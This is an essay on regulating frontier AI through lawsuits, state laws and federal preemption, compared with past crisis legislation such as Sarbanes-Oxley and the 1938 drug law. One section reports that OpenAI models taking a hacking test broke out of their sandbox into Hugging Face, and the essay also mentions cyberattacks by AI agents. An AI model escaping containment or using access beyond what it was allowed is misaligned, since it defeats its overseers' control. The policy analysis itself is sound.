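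The authors' lawyers asked for about $319 million in fees and costs, or 21% of the fund, according to AI Law Wiki. That would leave 79% for authors and publishers. Excluding defence costs, asbestos claimants kept about 61% of what their side received.

Two days after the Anthropic ruling, another judge in the same court ruled for Meta in a similar case, but only because the writers who sued had offered weak evidence that its models hurt their sales. The judge thought training on books without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. Neither ruling binds other courts. Copyright cases can settle how companies obtain their training data and what they pay for it, but copyright law treats a dangerous model trained on licensed books the same as a harmless one.

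### The states sue OpenAI

Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026 over harm to children. On October 14, eight more states filed separate suits that share many passages (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). These suits mainly accuse the company of breaking consumer-protection laws by claiming that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. Iowa added a claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. All eight states except Arizona have Republican attorneys general (Newsroom America, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026), so some of the strongest demands for AI limits come from the party whose leaders in Washington resist them.

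A court could fine OpenAI for misleading parents and order it to change ChatGPT. These are ordinary remedies that states have used against other companies. Some of the states also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that they are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). A judge would find that condition very hard to apply, because researchers don't have an agreed test for alignment. Nine state courts could also reach different answers.

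Florida's request is easier to turn into an order. In September the state asked the judge to stop OpenAI from developing models without outside guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. A judge could appoint an expert to decide whether the guardrails were adequate. OpenAI later said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The lawsuit may not have caused the pause, since OpenAI was also under pressure from Congress and its own staff that month. The request was still pending in mid-November.

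### A suit to stop frontier development

On November 12, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or releasing new models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the groups rely on California's law against unfair business practices and argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, meaning an activity that harms the health or comfort of a whole community. As evidence, they cite cyberattacks by AI agents and company leaders' warnings about the destruction of civilisation.

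The suit avoids the problem of the company that can't pay damages, because an injunction, a court order to stop, would apply before the disaster. Shavell describes an injunction as a form of regulation that private people start. The judge would therefore need to know what a regulator would, including how likely a catastrophe is and what society would lose if the company stopped.

The groups may not get that far. California lets private plaintiffs sue over unfair practices only if they have lost money or property. Its supreme court has accepted that an organisation can meet this test by diverting staff and money to respond to the practice, which gives the nonprofits a plausible argument. But judges can also decline a case if deciding it would mean setting complex economic policy, and ordering a halt to frontier AI would be a very clear example of that.

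Even a complete victory would bind only the five companies, and a Chinese developer could continue. The groups are more likely to win a ruling that lets the case proceed to the exchange of evidence, where they could demand internal documents. The tobacco suits had some of their greatest effects at that stage. But an early dismissal would give the companies a ruling to cite against later plaintiffs.

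The lawsuits may still affect Congress by giving AI companies more reason to want a law. After Florida's request, OpenAI said it wanted policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". Conflicting orders from several states would strengthen the case for a national law that overrides them. But many asbestos defendants also wanted Congress to protect them from lawsuits, and after three decades it still had not passed a law to do so.

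## Can states make AI rules when the national legislature does not?

States already regulate frontier AI. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report certain serious incidents. A similar New York law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois has passed a third. A state legislature, unlike a judge, can set duties for a whole industry before anyone has suffered harm. Its law can also matter outside the state, because other states may copy it or companies that dislike it may ask Congress for a single national rule.

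### How laws spread

Charles Shipan and Craig Volden's *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (2008) tracked the spread of smoking restrictions among the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000. Cities learned from earlier adopters, copied larger cities, responded to pressure from state governments and worried that their restaurants would lose customers to neighbouring towns. The effect of imitation faded sooner than the others.

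*Bottom-Up Federalism* (2006), an earlier paper by the two political scientists, examined how these local laws affected state legislatures. City restrictions made a statewide law more likely if the state had a professional legislature and strong health groups. In other states, they made a statewide law less likely, apparently because they relieved the pressure to act. State AI laws could give Congress a model to copy, or they could lead its members to feel that somebody else is handling the problem.

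State laws can also lead companies to support a federal law. In *Toward a Theory of Statutory Evolution* (1985), Elliott, Ackerman and Millian asked why Congress passed air-pollution laws in the 1960s, before environmental groups had much national power. They concluded that carmakers and coal companies had come to prefer one moderate federal law to many state laws, some of which might be strict. Seeking a federal law for this reason is often called defensive preemption.

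### Cars and California

In 1964 California required exhaust controls on new cars sold there from the 1966 model year, and legislators in New York and other states began proposing their own rules. Carmakers, which had resisted federal standards, accepted them in 1965. In 1967 they wanted Congress to override state standards. Congress did so, but exempted California after the state's members of Congress from both parties fought for it.

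California still has to ask the EPA for a waiver to set its own car emissions standards, and the agency must grant it unless it finds one of a few specified faults. Since 1977 other states have been able to adopt California's standards, provided the copy is exact, so a carmaker never has to meet more than two sets of rules. The federal standards of 1990 largely followed California's, and the political scientist David Vogel later called this upward pull the "California effect".

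DeShazo and Freeman (2007), in *Timing and Form of Federal Regulation*, expected state climate laws to push industry to seek legislation from Congress in the same way. They were partly right. In 2009 carmakers accepted national limits on greenhouse gases, which spared them a separate California standard, but a broader climate bill failed in the Senate.

The California exemption has proved easier to remove than most laws. In 2025 Congress cancelled three of the state's waivers, including one for rules that would have ended sales of new petrol-only cars by 2035. It used the Congressional Review Act, which lets simple majorities overturn recent agency rules without a filibuster. California and ten other states sued, arguing that a waiver isn't a rule. If an AI law let states exceed the federal standard only with an agency's permission, they could lose that permission just as quickly.

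### Letters about stolen data

California passed the first data-breach notification law in 2002. It requires companies to tell residents when someone steals their unencrypted personal information. In early 2005 the data broker ChoicePoint told roughly 35,000 Californians that criminals had obtained their records. The breach affected about 145,000 people across the country, and the company notified the others only after an outcry. Many states then passed similar laws, and in 2018 Alabama became the fiftieth state to do so.

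Companies also asked for a national law on data breach notices, and members of Congress introduced many bills. They disagreed over how serious a breach must be for a company to have to report it, and whether to override stronger state laws. In 2015, 47 state attorneys general urged Congress not to override them. Federal law still requires breach notices only in particular sectors, such as health care.

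Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) measured the benefit in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* They used consumers' reports to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 to compare states before and after they passed a law, and found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by about 6.1% on average. The gain is modest, and the reports are an imperfect measure because many victims never complain and a warning letter may lead more of them to do so. The study was possible only because states acted in different years. If Congress had passed a national law in 2003, there would have been no states without one to compare.

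Congress may have acted on cars but not on stolen data because complying with different state rules was a bigger problem for carmakers. Several incompatible exhaust standards would have forced them to build several versions of each car. After a data breach, a company with customers in 50 states can hire a law firm to work out which notice to send to whom. That is annoying, but avoiding it is seldom worth the concessions needed to get 60 votes in the Senate.

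### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's first attempt to regulate frontier AI was much stricter than the law it now has. Senate Bill 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Developers would have needed a way to shut a model down quickly and an outside audit every year, according to Legal Dive. Fines could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for later violations. For the cheapest model covered, the maximum fines would have been about $10 million and then $30 million.

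Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Eight of California's members of Congress had written to him that its concerns were "hypothetical", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give people "a false sense of security", according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. But SB 53, which he signed a year later, uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and its strictest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

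SB 53 mostly requires companies to disclose information. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, a developer must also publish a transparency report before releasing a frontier model, covering its intended uses and summarizing any assessment of catastrophic risk. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

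Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to that office, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The reports go to the legislature and the governor, but the public can't obtain them through records requests (CalMatters, 2025). From 2027 the office will publish anonymised summaries.

### New York and Illinois follow

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California had finished SB 53, so it could not have learned from California's results. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after changes that brought it much closer to California's. Illinois passed its own version, SB 315, in 2026. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, covers the main differences.

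| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Takes effect | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 | 2027 |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Outside audits | Yearly | Optional | Optional | Required |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
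| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Early versions of SB 53 and the RAISE Act required outside evaluation, but lawmakers in both states dropped the requirement. CSIS finds that the same companies, researchers and campaign groups took part in most of these debates and that state lawmakers coordinated with each other, which resembles imitation more than learning. This also helps explain why the moderate bills passed, since they largely require what leading companies had already promised to do.

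New York is still building the office that will run its law. The office made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Its registration portal opened on November 10, and the attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit a week later (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Chip Dispatch, 2026, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*). For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum first fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

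Registration may be useful in itself because companies rarely publish how much computing power they use, so outsiders can't be sure which companies these laws cover. In May 2026, public estimates put only three models above the threshold, all from xAI and OpenAI.

### The first test

SB 53 had been in force for about half a year when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. State officials told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The law's reporting rule covers incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm. It also covers dangerously deceptive behaviour by a model, except during a test designed to provoke it. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and the models were taking a hacking test when they escaped.

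Californians learned what happened because OpenAI and Hugging Face chose to tell them. OpenAI also let two research groups investigate, but the groups could study only 18 days of activity and agreed not to judge the company's safeguards. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the assembly's privacy committee, told the hearing it was unclear whether "anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

States that copy a law before anyone has used it also copy its gaps. The RAISE Act, for example, probably wouldn't have covered the breach either. Its definition of a critical safety incident, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), includes a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury.

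Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He had a stake in that claim, as the bill's author and a candidate for Congress, but its annual audits and shutdown requirement do bear directly on what went wrong. It is less clear whether they would have prevented the escape, because an annual auditor might easily miss a flaw in one internal service. Regular audits would, however, have made it harder for OpenAI to decide what investigators could see.

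The failure led California to act within weeks. In September Newsom signed two laws that set up a framework for independent AI audits and a registry of auditors (Ramos, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). Legislators had introduced both bills in early 2025, so the proposals were ready before the window opened, as Kingdon's account would suggest. Newsom also ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules, including a version of the shutdown requirement he had vetoed (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The order cited "inaction by Congress". In December a new bill, the Assure Act, proposed placing outside auditors in major AI companies and extending the state's rules to more developers (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*).

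### The fight over preemption

In May 2025, before most of these laws existed, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws into their main budget bill. Democrats could not filibuster the bill, but many Republicans also opposed the moratorium, including governors and senators who wanted to protect children and musicians from AI. The Senate removed the moratorium on July 1 by 99 votes to 1. Supporters such as Ted Cruz voted with the majority once they knew they had lost, so the margin overstates the opposition.

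That month the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that agencies consider a state's AI rules when they award federal money. In November Republican lawmakers were again circulating language to override state laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). The attempt to put it in the defence bill also failed.

Trump then issued an executive order on December 11, 2025. It set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. It also asked the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission to look for ways to override state rules, and told officials to draft a national law.

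The order can't override state laws, and the net neutrality rulings suggest that the Federal Communications Commission can't either without authority from Congress. The Justice Department could argue that a state AI law unfairly burdens commerce between states. But in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on how farmers raise pigs, although most of the pork sold there came from other states. The privacy group EPIC has contested each of the administration's attempts to override state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

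Federal challenges seem to have had little effect on the frontier laws so far. In August, the consultancy KPMG (2026) still described challenges to state AI laws as only a possibility. According to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, the main court fight has been over Colorado's AI law. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that Hochul signed the RAISE Act within weeks of the order and that states were regulating AI more by June. The threat of federal challenges may still have kept legislators from introducing some bills.

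Obernolte and Trahan's June 2026 draft took the ordinary route of asking Congress to override state laws on developing AI models, in this case for three years. A document from Trahan's office said the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", with state attorneys general helping to enforce the national version, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). California's requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data would have lapsed. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn a floor into a ceiling.

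The FRONTIER Act later narrowed the override to new state duties like those it would impose. Others would keep all stricter state laws and have Congress set only a minimum, as it does for wages. Maria Cantwell's objection to a weak federal standard is consistent with that approach. Smith expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterms, even if the elections make a federal standard more likely.

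### One rule or many?

One good argument for a national rule is that the federal government has the classified information and specialist staff needed to judge whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, and a new state office does not. Companies also face different deadlines, definitions and enforcers in each state, and states have introduced hundreds of AI bills. Compliance costs burden small firms most, although the state laws on frontier models largely exempt them.

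The inconsistencies among state frontier AI laws are minor. A company that reports an incident within 72 hours also meets a 15-day deadline, and an audit done for Illinois won't break any rule in California. These duties add up but don't contradict each other, so they resemble data-breach notification rules more than vehicle exhaust standards. That could change if one state required a safeguard that another banned.

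The usual argument for state laws is that they let the country experiment. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that disclosure leaves room to build rules around demonstrated risks, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a fast-changing technology. Both publishers are free-market think tanks, which suggests that the dispute over state power isn't simply between supporters and opponents of regulation. The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) adds that California's SB 53 was designed to produce evidence for later policy, because acting too early could entrench bad rules and acting too late could leave people unprotected.

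Experiments of this kind work less well for frontier models than for identity theft. Romanosky and colleagues could compare victims in different states, but California, New York and Illinois all regulate the same few companies. If outside audits in Illinois make a model safer, Californians who use that model benefit too, so comparing the two states would not measure the audits' effect. Researchers could still compare companies before and after a law, or learn which kinds of report officials find useful, but California currently withholds much of that evidence.

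The stronger argument for state laws is that they protect people until Congress acts. Congress has failed for more than twenty years to replace state data breach laws with a national one, and Californians would have spent that time without such a law if their state had waited for Congress.

### Would preemption leave a vacuum?

A weak federal law could leave less protection than no federal law. In the earlier example of a 100-member Senate, no bill can change a law that stands between 34 and 60. Suppose strict state laws make companies behave as if national policy stood at 50, and Congress replaces them with a federal standard at 40. If that standard proves inadequate, senators can't raise it back to 50, and the states can't either. The 1974 pension law had this effect on employers' health plans.

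The evidence from banking is more direct. In 2004 the federal agency that supervises national banks exempted them from state laws against abusive mortgages. *The Impact of Federal Preemption of State Antipredatory Lending Laws on the Foreclosure Crisis* (Ding, Quercia and colleagues, 2012) found that mortgages from the exempted lenders then became riskier than those from lenders that still had to obey the state laws. Congress narrowed the exemption in 2010, after the financial crisis.

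The House draft required independent assessments, which California and New York don't, and allowed fines of up to $1 million a day. The danger would be greatest if the override of state laws took effect before an agency had written the federal rules. Congress could avoid this by leaving each state duty in force until its federal replacement applies.

The three-year limit also changes who gains from gridlock. Under a permanent override, opponents of regulation would only have to block new bills, but under a temporary one, states would regain their powers automatically unless supporters of the override won a new vote. Congress may keep extending a temporary override, however. In 1998 it banned new state taxes on internet access for three years, then renewed the ban repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016 as part of a trade bill.

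### How a few states can set national rules

A company can't easily train one frontier model for New York and another for Ohio. If it wants to sell in every large state, it has to satisfy the strictest of them, and people everywhere can read the safety framework it publishes for California. The GW Regulatory Studies Center thinks California, New York and Illinois may shape national policy for this reason. California has unusual influence because 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are there, according to the California Governor's Office's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026).

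The effect doesn't extend to everything the laws require. Incident reports go to officials in one state, and people elsewhere learn nothing from them unless a company or a government publishes them. A company could also delay a product in a strict state, though giving up the California market would be expensive.

Opponents of a strict rule can stop it in Congress by blocking it at any one of several points, but across the states they have to win in every large market, because a single strict law can bind the whole industry. Newsom's veto stopped compulsory audits in California, and New York dropped them too, but Illinois kept them. AI companies therefore have a strong reason to want federal preemption, even in exchange for some federal duties. The reach of state laws also means that people in Texas or Ohio live under rules their own representatives never voted on, a fair complaint that only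 Congress can properly answer.

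## Do laws passed after a crisis turn out well?

Some laws passed after a crisis turn out well. The US Congress passed the 1938 drug law after a poisonous medicine killed about 100 people, and the law still requires companies to show that a new drug is safe before they sell it. Britain passed the Dangerous Dogs Act in 1991 after a series of severe attacks, but English hospitals now admit far more people with dog bites than they did in the 1990s.

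A good law should address the cause of the harm, and its benefits should justify its costs. It should also last, but be possible to correct when part of it proves mistaken. These last two goals conflict to some extent, since whatever makes a law hard to repeal can also make it hard to amend.

The survival of a law passed after a crisis is weak evidence that it is a good law, because gridlock preserves bad laws as well as good ones. In the earlier example of a 100-member Senate and a president hostile to regulation, suppose the law stands at 30. In a calm year, senator 34 will accept nothing stricter than 37. After a disaster, every senator wants ten points more regulation than usual, so senator 34 votes like senator 44 and will accept anything up to 57. Congress passes a bill at 55. A year later the senators have returned to their old views, but the law stays at 55 because no bill can change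 a law between 34 and 60. Whether the law is a success depends on whether the senators judged the danger better during the alarm or after it.

### The case against Sarbanes-Oxley

The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding its debts, and the telecoms company WorldCom admitted in June 2002 that it had overstated its profits by billions of dollars. Congress then passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which tightened the rules on company accounts and the firms that audit them. No senator voted against the final bill, and President Bush signed it on July 30, 2002.

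The best-known attack on the Act is *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005), by the Yale law professor Roberta Romano, which examined four of its rules. A company's audit committee, the directors who oversee its accounts, had to be entirely independent of management. Auditors could no longer sell most consulting services to the companies they audited. Companies could not lend money to their executives, and executives had to certify the accounts personally.

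Romano called these rules "recycled ideas" that activists had promoted for years, and argued that research already gave reasons to doubt them. Of 16 studies on audit committees, ten found no benefit from complete independence and one had mixed results. Romano thought three of the other five were too flawed to rely on. Most studies of consulting found that it didn't make audits worse. The Senate added the ban on loans on the floor without debate, although earlier drafts had only required companies to disclose such loans.

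The rules also fitted the scandal poorly. Stock exchanges had required independent audit committees since 1999, two years before Enron collapsed. The concern about consulting was better founded, because Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing in 2000 and about $27 million for other work.

Romano explains the result with Kingdon's idea of a policy window. Normally, business groups and accountants would have contested the proposals and told legislators about the contrary evidence. In 2002, the scandals had discredited both groups, an election was near, and Republicans dropped their own bill for the Democrats' version because they feared looking obstructive. In this account, the crisis removed the opposition that blocks good ideas but also usually exposes bad ones.

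The rules were also expensive for small companies. In a survey that Romano cites, companies with revenue over $5 billion expected to spend about $2.9 million on outside help with the Act's requirements for financial controls. Companies with revenue under $25 million expected to spend about $222,000, or about 15 times as much relative to their revenue. Only ten small companies answered the survey, so the ratio is rough.

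Romano sees the same pattern in older financial laws. Grain prices collapsed after the First World War because European farms were producing again. Farm groups blamed speculators, and in 1921 Congress regulated trading in grain futures, but this did nothing about the surplus. The economist Oliver Hart reached a similar view of the 2002 Act in *Regulation and Sarbanes-Oxley* (2009), arguing that regulation often comes from the public's need for action in a crisis and not from sound principles.

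### How alarm spreads

Public alarm can grow much faster than the evidence for it. People judge how common a danger is partly by how easily examples come to mind, so a vivid story makes it seem more likely. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, described how each person who expresses alarm makes the danger more familiar to others, who then express alarm too. Some people join in because they assume that those already alarmed know something. Others disagree but keep quiet to avoid disapproval.

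Suppose 100 people attend a meeting about a chemical in their town's water. Twenty are alarmed, 30 are unsure and 50 doubt that there is a problem. The alarmed people speak first, and the unsure ones believe them. Half the room is now demanding action on behalf of sick children, and none of the doubters wants to object. The mayor hears 50 people call for a ban and nobody oppose it, although the other 50 have doubts.

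Kuran and Sunstein call the activists who try to start such a process "availability entrepreneurs". They accept that these campaigns sometimes do good, but blame them for inconsistent health rules and mass anxiety about foods with no confirmed hazard. Their remedies include better insulating civil servants from public pressure and creating a scientific database that anyone can consult. A database would help much less with a possible AI catastrophe, on which experts disagree widely, than with dangers that scientists have already measured, such as pesticide residues.

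The theory explains why alarm can exceed what the evidence supports, but people can't use it to tell a false alarm from a justified one while the alarm is growing. Campaigners for the 1938 drug law also relied on vivid stories and public pressure. According to ACSH, a pro-industry science group, mothers of children killed by the medicine wrote to President Roosevelt, and women's organisations campaigned for the strongest possible law.

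### What Sarbanes-Oxley cost and achieved

Romano deliberately left out the part of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act that its defenders consider most important. Before 2002, accountants largely regulated themselves, under a part-time board that audit firms dominated. The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to set auditing standards, inspect auditors' work and punish misconduct. It also required companies to report weaknesses in their internal controls, such as the requirement for two signatures on a large payment, and made most of them pay an auditor to confirm the report. Auditors had missed or tolerated the frauds that prompted the Act, so these provisions addressed the cause much better than the ban on company loans to executives did.

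John Coates, a Harvard law professor, defended the Act in *The Goals and Promise of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2007). He mainly argued that its costs are easier to measure than its benefits, because companies pay the costs at once, while the benefits, such as fewer frauds and cheaper capital, are spread over many years and millions of investors.

Coates and Srinivasan (2014) reviewed more than 120 studies in *SOX after Ten Years*. In the first year, the 1,000 largest companies spent an average of $5.9 million each on the internal-control rules. Surveys found that total costs were 15% to 40% lower by the second year. In 2007 the PCAOB let auditors concentrate on the biggest risks and rely more on other people's checks, and costs fell by about another quarter. By 2012 companies worth less than $10 billion were paying their auditors an average of about $350,000 for internal-control work.

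Several measures of accounting quality improved over the same years. The share of companies whose auditors found their controls inadequate fell from 16.9% in 2005 to 2.4% in 2010. Auditors uncovered 6% of detected frauds before the Act and 24% afterwards. The number of companies correcting their published accounts rose at first, probably because auditors were looking harder, and then fell steeply.

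None of this proves that the Act caused the improvement, because it applied to nearly every large American company and left few similar ones for comparison. Companies might have become more careful after Enron without any law. Some of the evidence against the Act has the same problem. Two studies found that American companies invested less after 2002 than British or Canadian ones, and attributed the difference to the Act. But another study, which compared small companies just above and below the size at which the internal-control rules applied, found that investment had fallen in both groups and that the wider decline had begun by 1999, before the Act passed.

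Opinion surveys don't settle the matter either. In a survey by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, only 19% of companies saw a net benefit from the internal-control rules in the first full years after the 2007 changes, though 26% expected one in the year then under way. But companies pay for the checks, while much of the benefit goes to investors. Coates and Srinivasan conclude that research on the Act's overall effect on society remains inconclusive. In *Criticizing the Critics*, Brown (2006) had also found the data inadequate but thought that the Act, despite its uneven drafting, had improved how companies were run.

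Romano warned that the Sarbanes-Oxley rules would be hard to undo because Congress had written them into a statute. She was partly right, since the rules on audit committees and consulting had hardly changed by 2014. But Congress had left the PCAOB and the SEC room to loosen the most expensive requirement, the auditor's check on internal controls, and they did. Congress also permanently exempted small companies from that requirement in 2010, and in 2012 it exempted most newly listed companies for up to five years.

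The loosening may go much further. In May 2026 the SEC proposed to require the auditor's check only from companies in its largest size class, and to raise the threshold for that class from $700 million to $2 billion in the value of publicly tradable shares, according to King & Spalding's *SEC Proposes Reforms to Registered Offering Framework and Public Company Reporting Requirements* (2026). The Center for Audit Quality, which represents auditors, says about 60% of the companies that now need the check would be exempt. The National Law Review reports that the companies still covered would be only 19.2% of the total but would account for 93.5% of that share value.

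The PCAOB has also survived, despite a 2025 attempt in Congress to abolish it. According to *PCAOB updates agenda after comment period* (Hagy, 2026), the board was revising its plans for new standards in October 2026, after its first public comment period on them. In *Testimony of John C. Coates IV*, Coates (2025) told Congress that Japan and the European Union had adopted similar rules in 2006, and that the board had won access to auditors in China in 2022. Coates has advised the board, so he is not a neutral witness, but access to Chinese auditors is a benefit nobody had in mind in 2002.

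### The medicine that killed 105 people

In autumn 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company sold an early antibacterial drug as a sweet liquid called Elixir Sulfanilamide. The company's chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous, and nobody had tested the mixture on animals. It killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*. American companies didn't need government approval to sell a new drug. Officials could seize the product only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it didn't.

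Reformers had by then spent more than four years trying to replace the 1906 food and drug law, and the book *Food and drug legislation in the New Deal* describes the whole effort as a five-year battle between interest groups. Roosevelt signed the new law in June 1938, about eight months after the deaths. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (Carpenter and Sin, 2007) uses this law to examine the common claim that new regulation follows tragedy.

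Reformers had a bill ready before the crisis, as Kingdon would recommend, but it lacked the most important rule. *Part II*, a history by the Food and Drug Administration, lists what they had wanted since the early 1930s, including food standards, factory inspections, and controls on cosmetics and advertising. Senator Royal Copeland did not add the requirement to show that new drugs were safe until after the deaths. With it, the Act became the first law to require testing before sale, according to the Cry Wolf Project's *Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*. So the best part of the Act was new and written in a hurry, but it was also simple, and its drafters knew exactly what had gone wrong.

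The rule later prevented a much larger disaster. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, used the 1938 Act to keep asking for better safety evidence until doctors discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. More than 10,000 babies worldwide were born with these defects, but only 17 in the United States, according to the usual count.

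The thalidomide case also exposed a gap in the law, because the manufacturer had legally given the drug to more than 1,000 American doctors as an experiment. Congress tightened the rules on such trials in 1962 and required companies to show that their drugs worked. Senator Estes Kefauver had pursued drug reform since 1959, but his bill stalled until the thalidomide story broke. *History of Federal Regulation* lists more than a dozen later food, drug and device laws, including a 1983 act to encourage drugs for rare diseases and a 1992 act that let the FDA charge companies fees, which paid for faster reviews.

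The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the 1962 drug amendments, passed after the thalidomide crisis, had cut the number of new drugs by more than half, so some patients went without useful medicines. Other researchers replied that the decline had started earlier and that many of the missing drugs would not have worked. The dispute is mostly about the 1962 rules, and few people want to go back to selling drugs without any safety testing.

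### Oil tankers after the *Exxon Valdez*

For years before the *Exxon Valdez* spill in 1989, the House had wanted a national limit on what shipowners would pay for an oil spill, which would have overridden stricter state laws. Senators from coastal states, led by George Mitchell of Maine, refused to give those laws up. After the spill, the House gave way, and the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 let states keep stronger rules. It passed 360 to 0 in the House and 99 to 0 in the Senate, 17 months after the spill.

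The Act made shipowners pay for clean-up and damage even if they weren't at fault, usually up to a limit. It required companies to prepare spill response plans, and new tankers to have double hulls. Older single-hulled tankers had to leave American trade by 2015. In Prince William Sound, where the *Exxon Valdez* had struck a reef, single-hulled tankers needed at least two escort vessels. The Act also barred from the Sound any ship that had spilled more than a million gallons since March 22, 1989. This included the *Exxon Valdez*, which had run aground on March 24.

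According to the Coast Guard, about 7 million gallons of oil a year spilled into American waters from 1985 to 1989, and about 2 million a year from 1991 to 1995. Even without the *Exxon Valdez*, the earlier average is about 5 million. Spills had already been falling since the 1970s, so the Act can't explain the whole drop. But the number of large tanker spills worldwide fell only from about nine a year in the 1980s to about eight in the 1990s, according to the industry body ITOPF, so something specific to American waters had probably changed.

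The early fall probably happened because the threat of paying for a spill made shipowners more careful straight away. Double hulls can't explain it, because few tankers had them by 1995. Yip, Talley and Jin (2011) later found that a double hull reduced the oil lost in an accident by 62% on average for tankers and 20% for barges. But Brown and Savage (1996) estimated that double hulls would cost considerably more than the damage they prevented. The liability rules, which received less public attention, may therefore have been better value for money.

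The Act worked less well for spills from offshore drilling. It capped a drilling company's damages at $75 million, not counting clean-up costs. In 2010 the *Deepwater Horizon* drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, and more than 130 million gallons of oil escaped. BP waived the cap and paid tens of billions of dollars, but a smaller company might have gone bankrupt or relied on the cap. Officials could raise the cap for inflation but did not do so until 2014, 24 years after the Act passed.

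### Britain's ban on four types of dog

In the spring of 1991 British newspapers reported several dog attacks, including one in Bradford in which a pit bull terrier badly injured six-year-old Rukhsana Khan. The home secretary, Kenneth Baker, announced a ban within days. The House of Commons took the Dangerous Dogs Bill through all its stages in one day in June, and the law took effect on August 12.

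The Act banned four types of dog, including the pit bull terrier and the Japanese tosa. Police identified a banned dog by its appearance, and an owner who disagreed had to prove them wrong. Courts had to order a dog destroyed if its owner had broken certain rules, such as keeping it muzzled in public.

Britain's Dangerous Dogs Act 1991 banned certain types of dog, but most bites came from other dogs. Klaassen, Buckley and Esmail (1996) compared bite patients at an Aberdeen hospital before the Act and two years after it. They found that the banned types had caused only a small share of the injuries, and they found no sign that the law had reduced bites. Hospital admissions for dog bites in England rose from 6.3 per 100,000 people in 1998 to 15.0 in 2018 (Tulloch et al., 2021). The RSPCA, an animal charity, counted 30 deaths in dog attacks between 1991 and 2016, and banned types were not involved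 in 21 of them.

These figures can't rule out that, without the ban, pit bulls would have become more common and killed more people. Admissions may also have risen because people owned more dogs or doctors admitted patients more readily. But the law was supposed to do much more than reduce pit bull attacks, and it did little about badly controlled dogs of other types in the home, where many bites happen.

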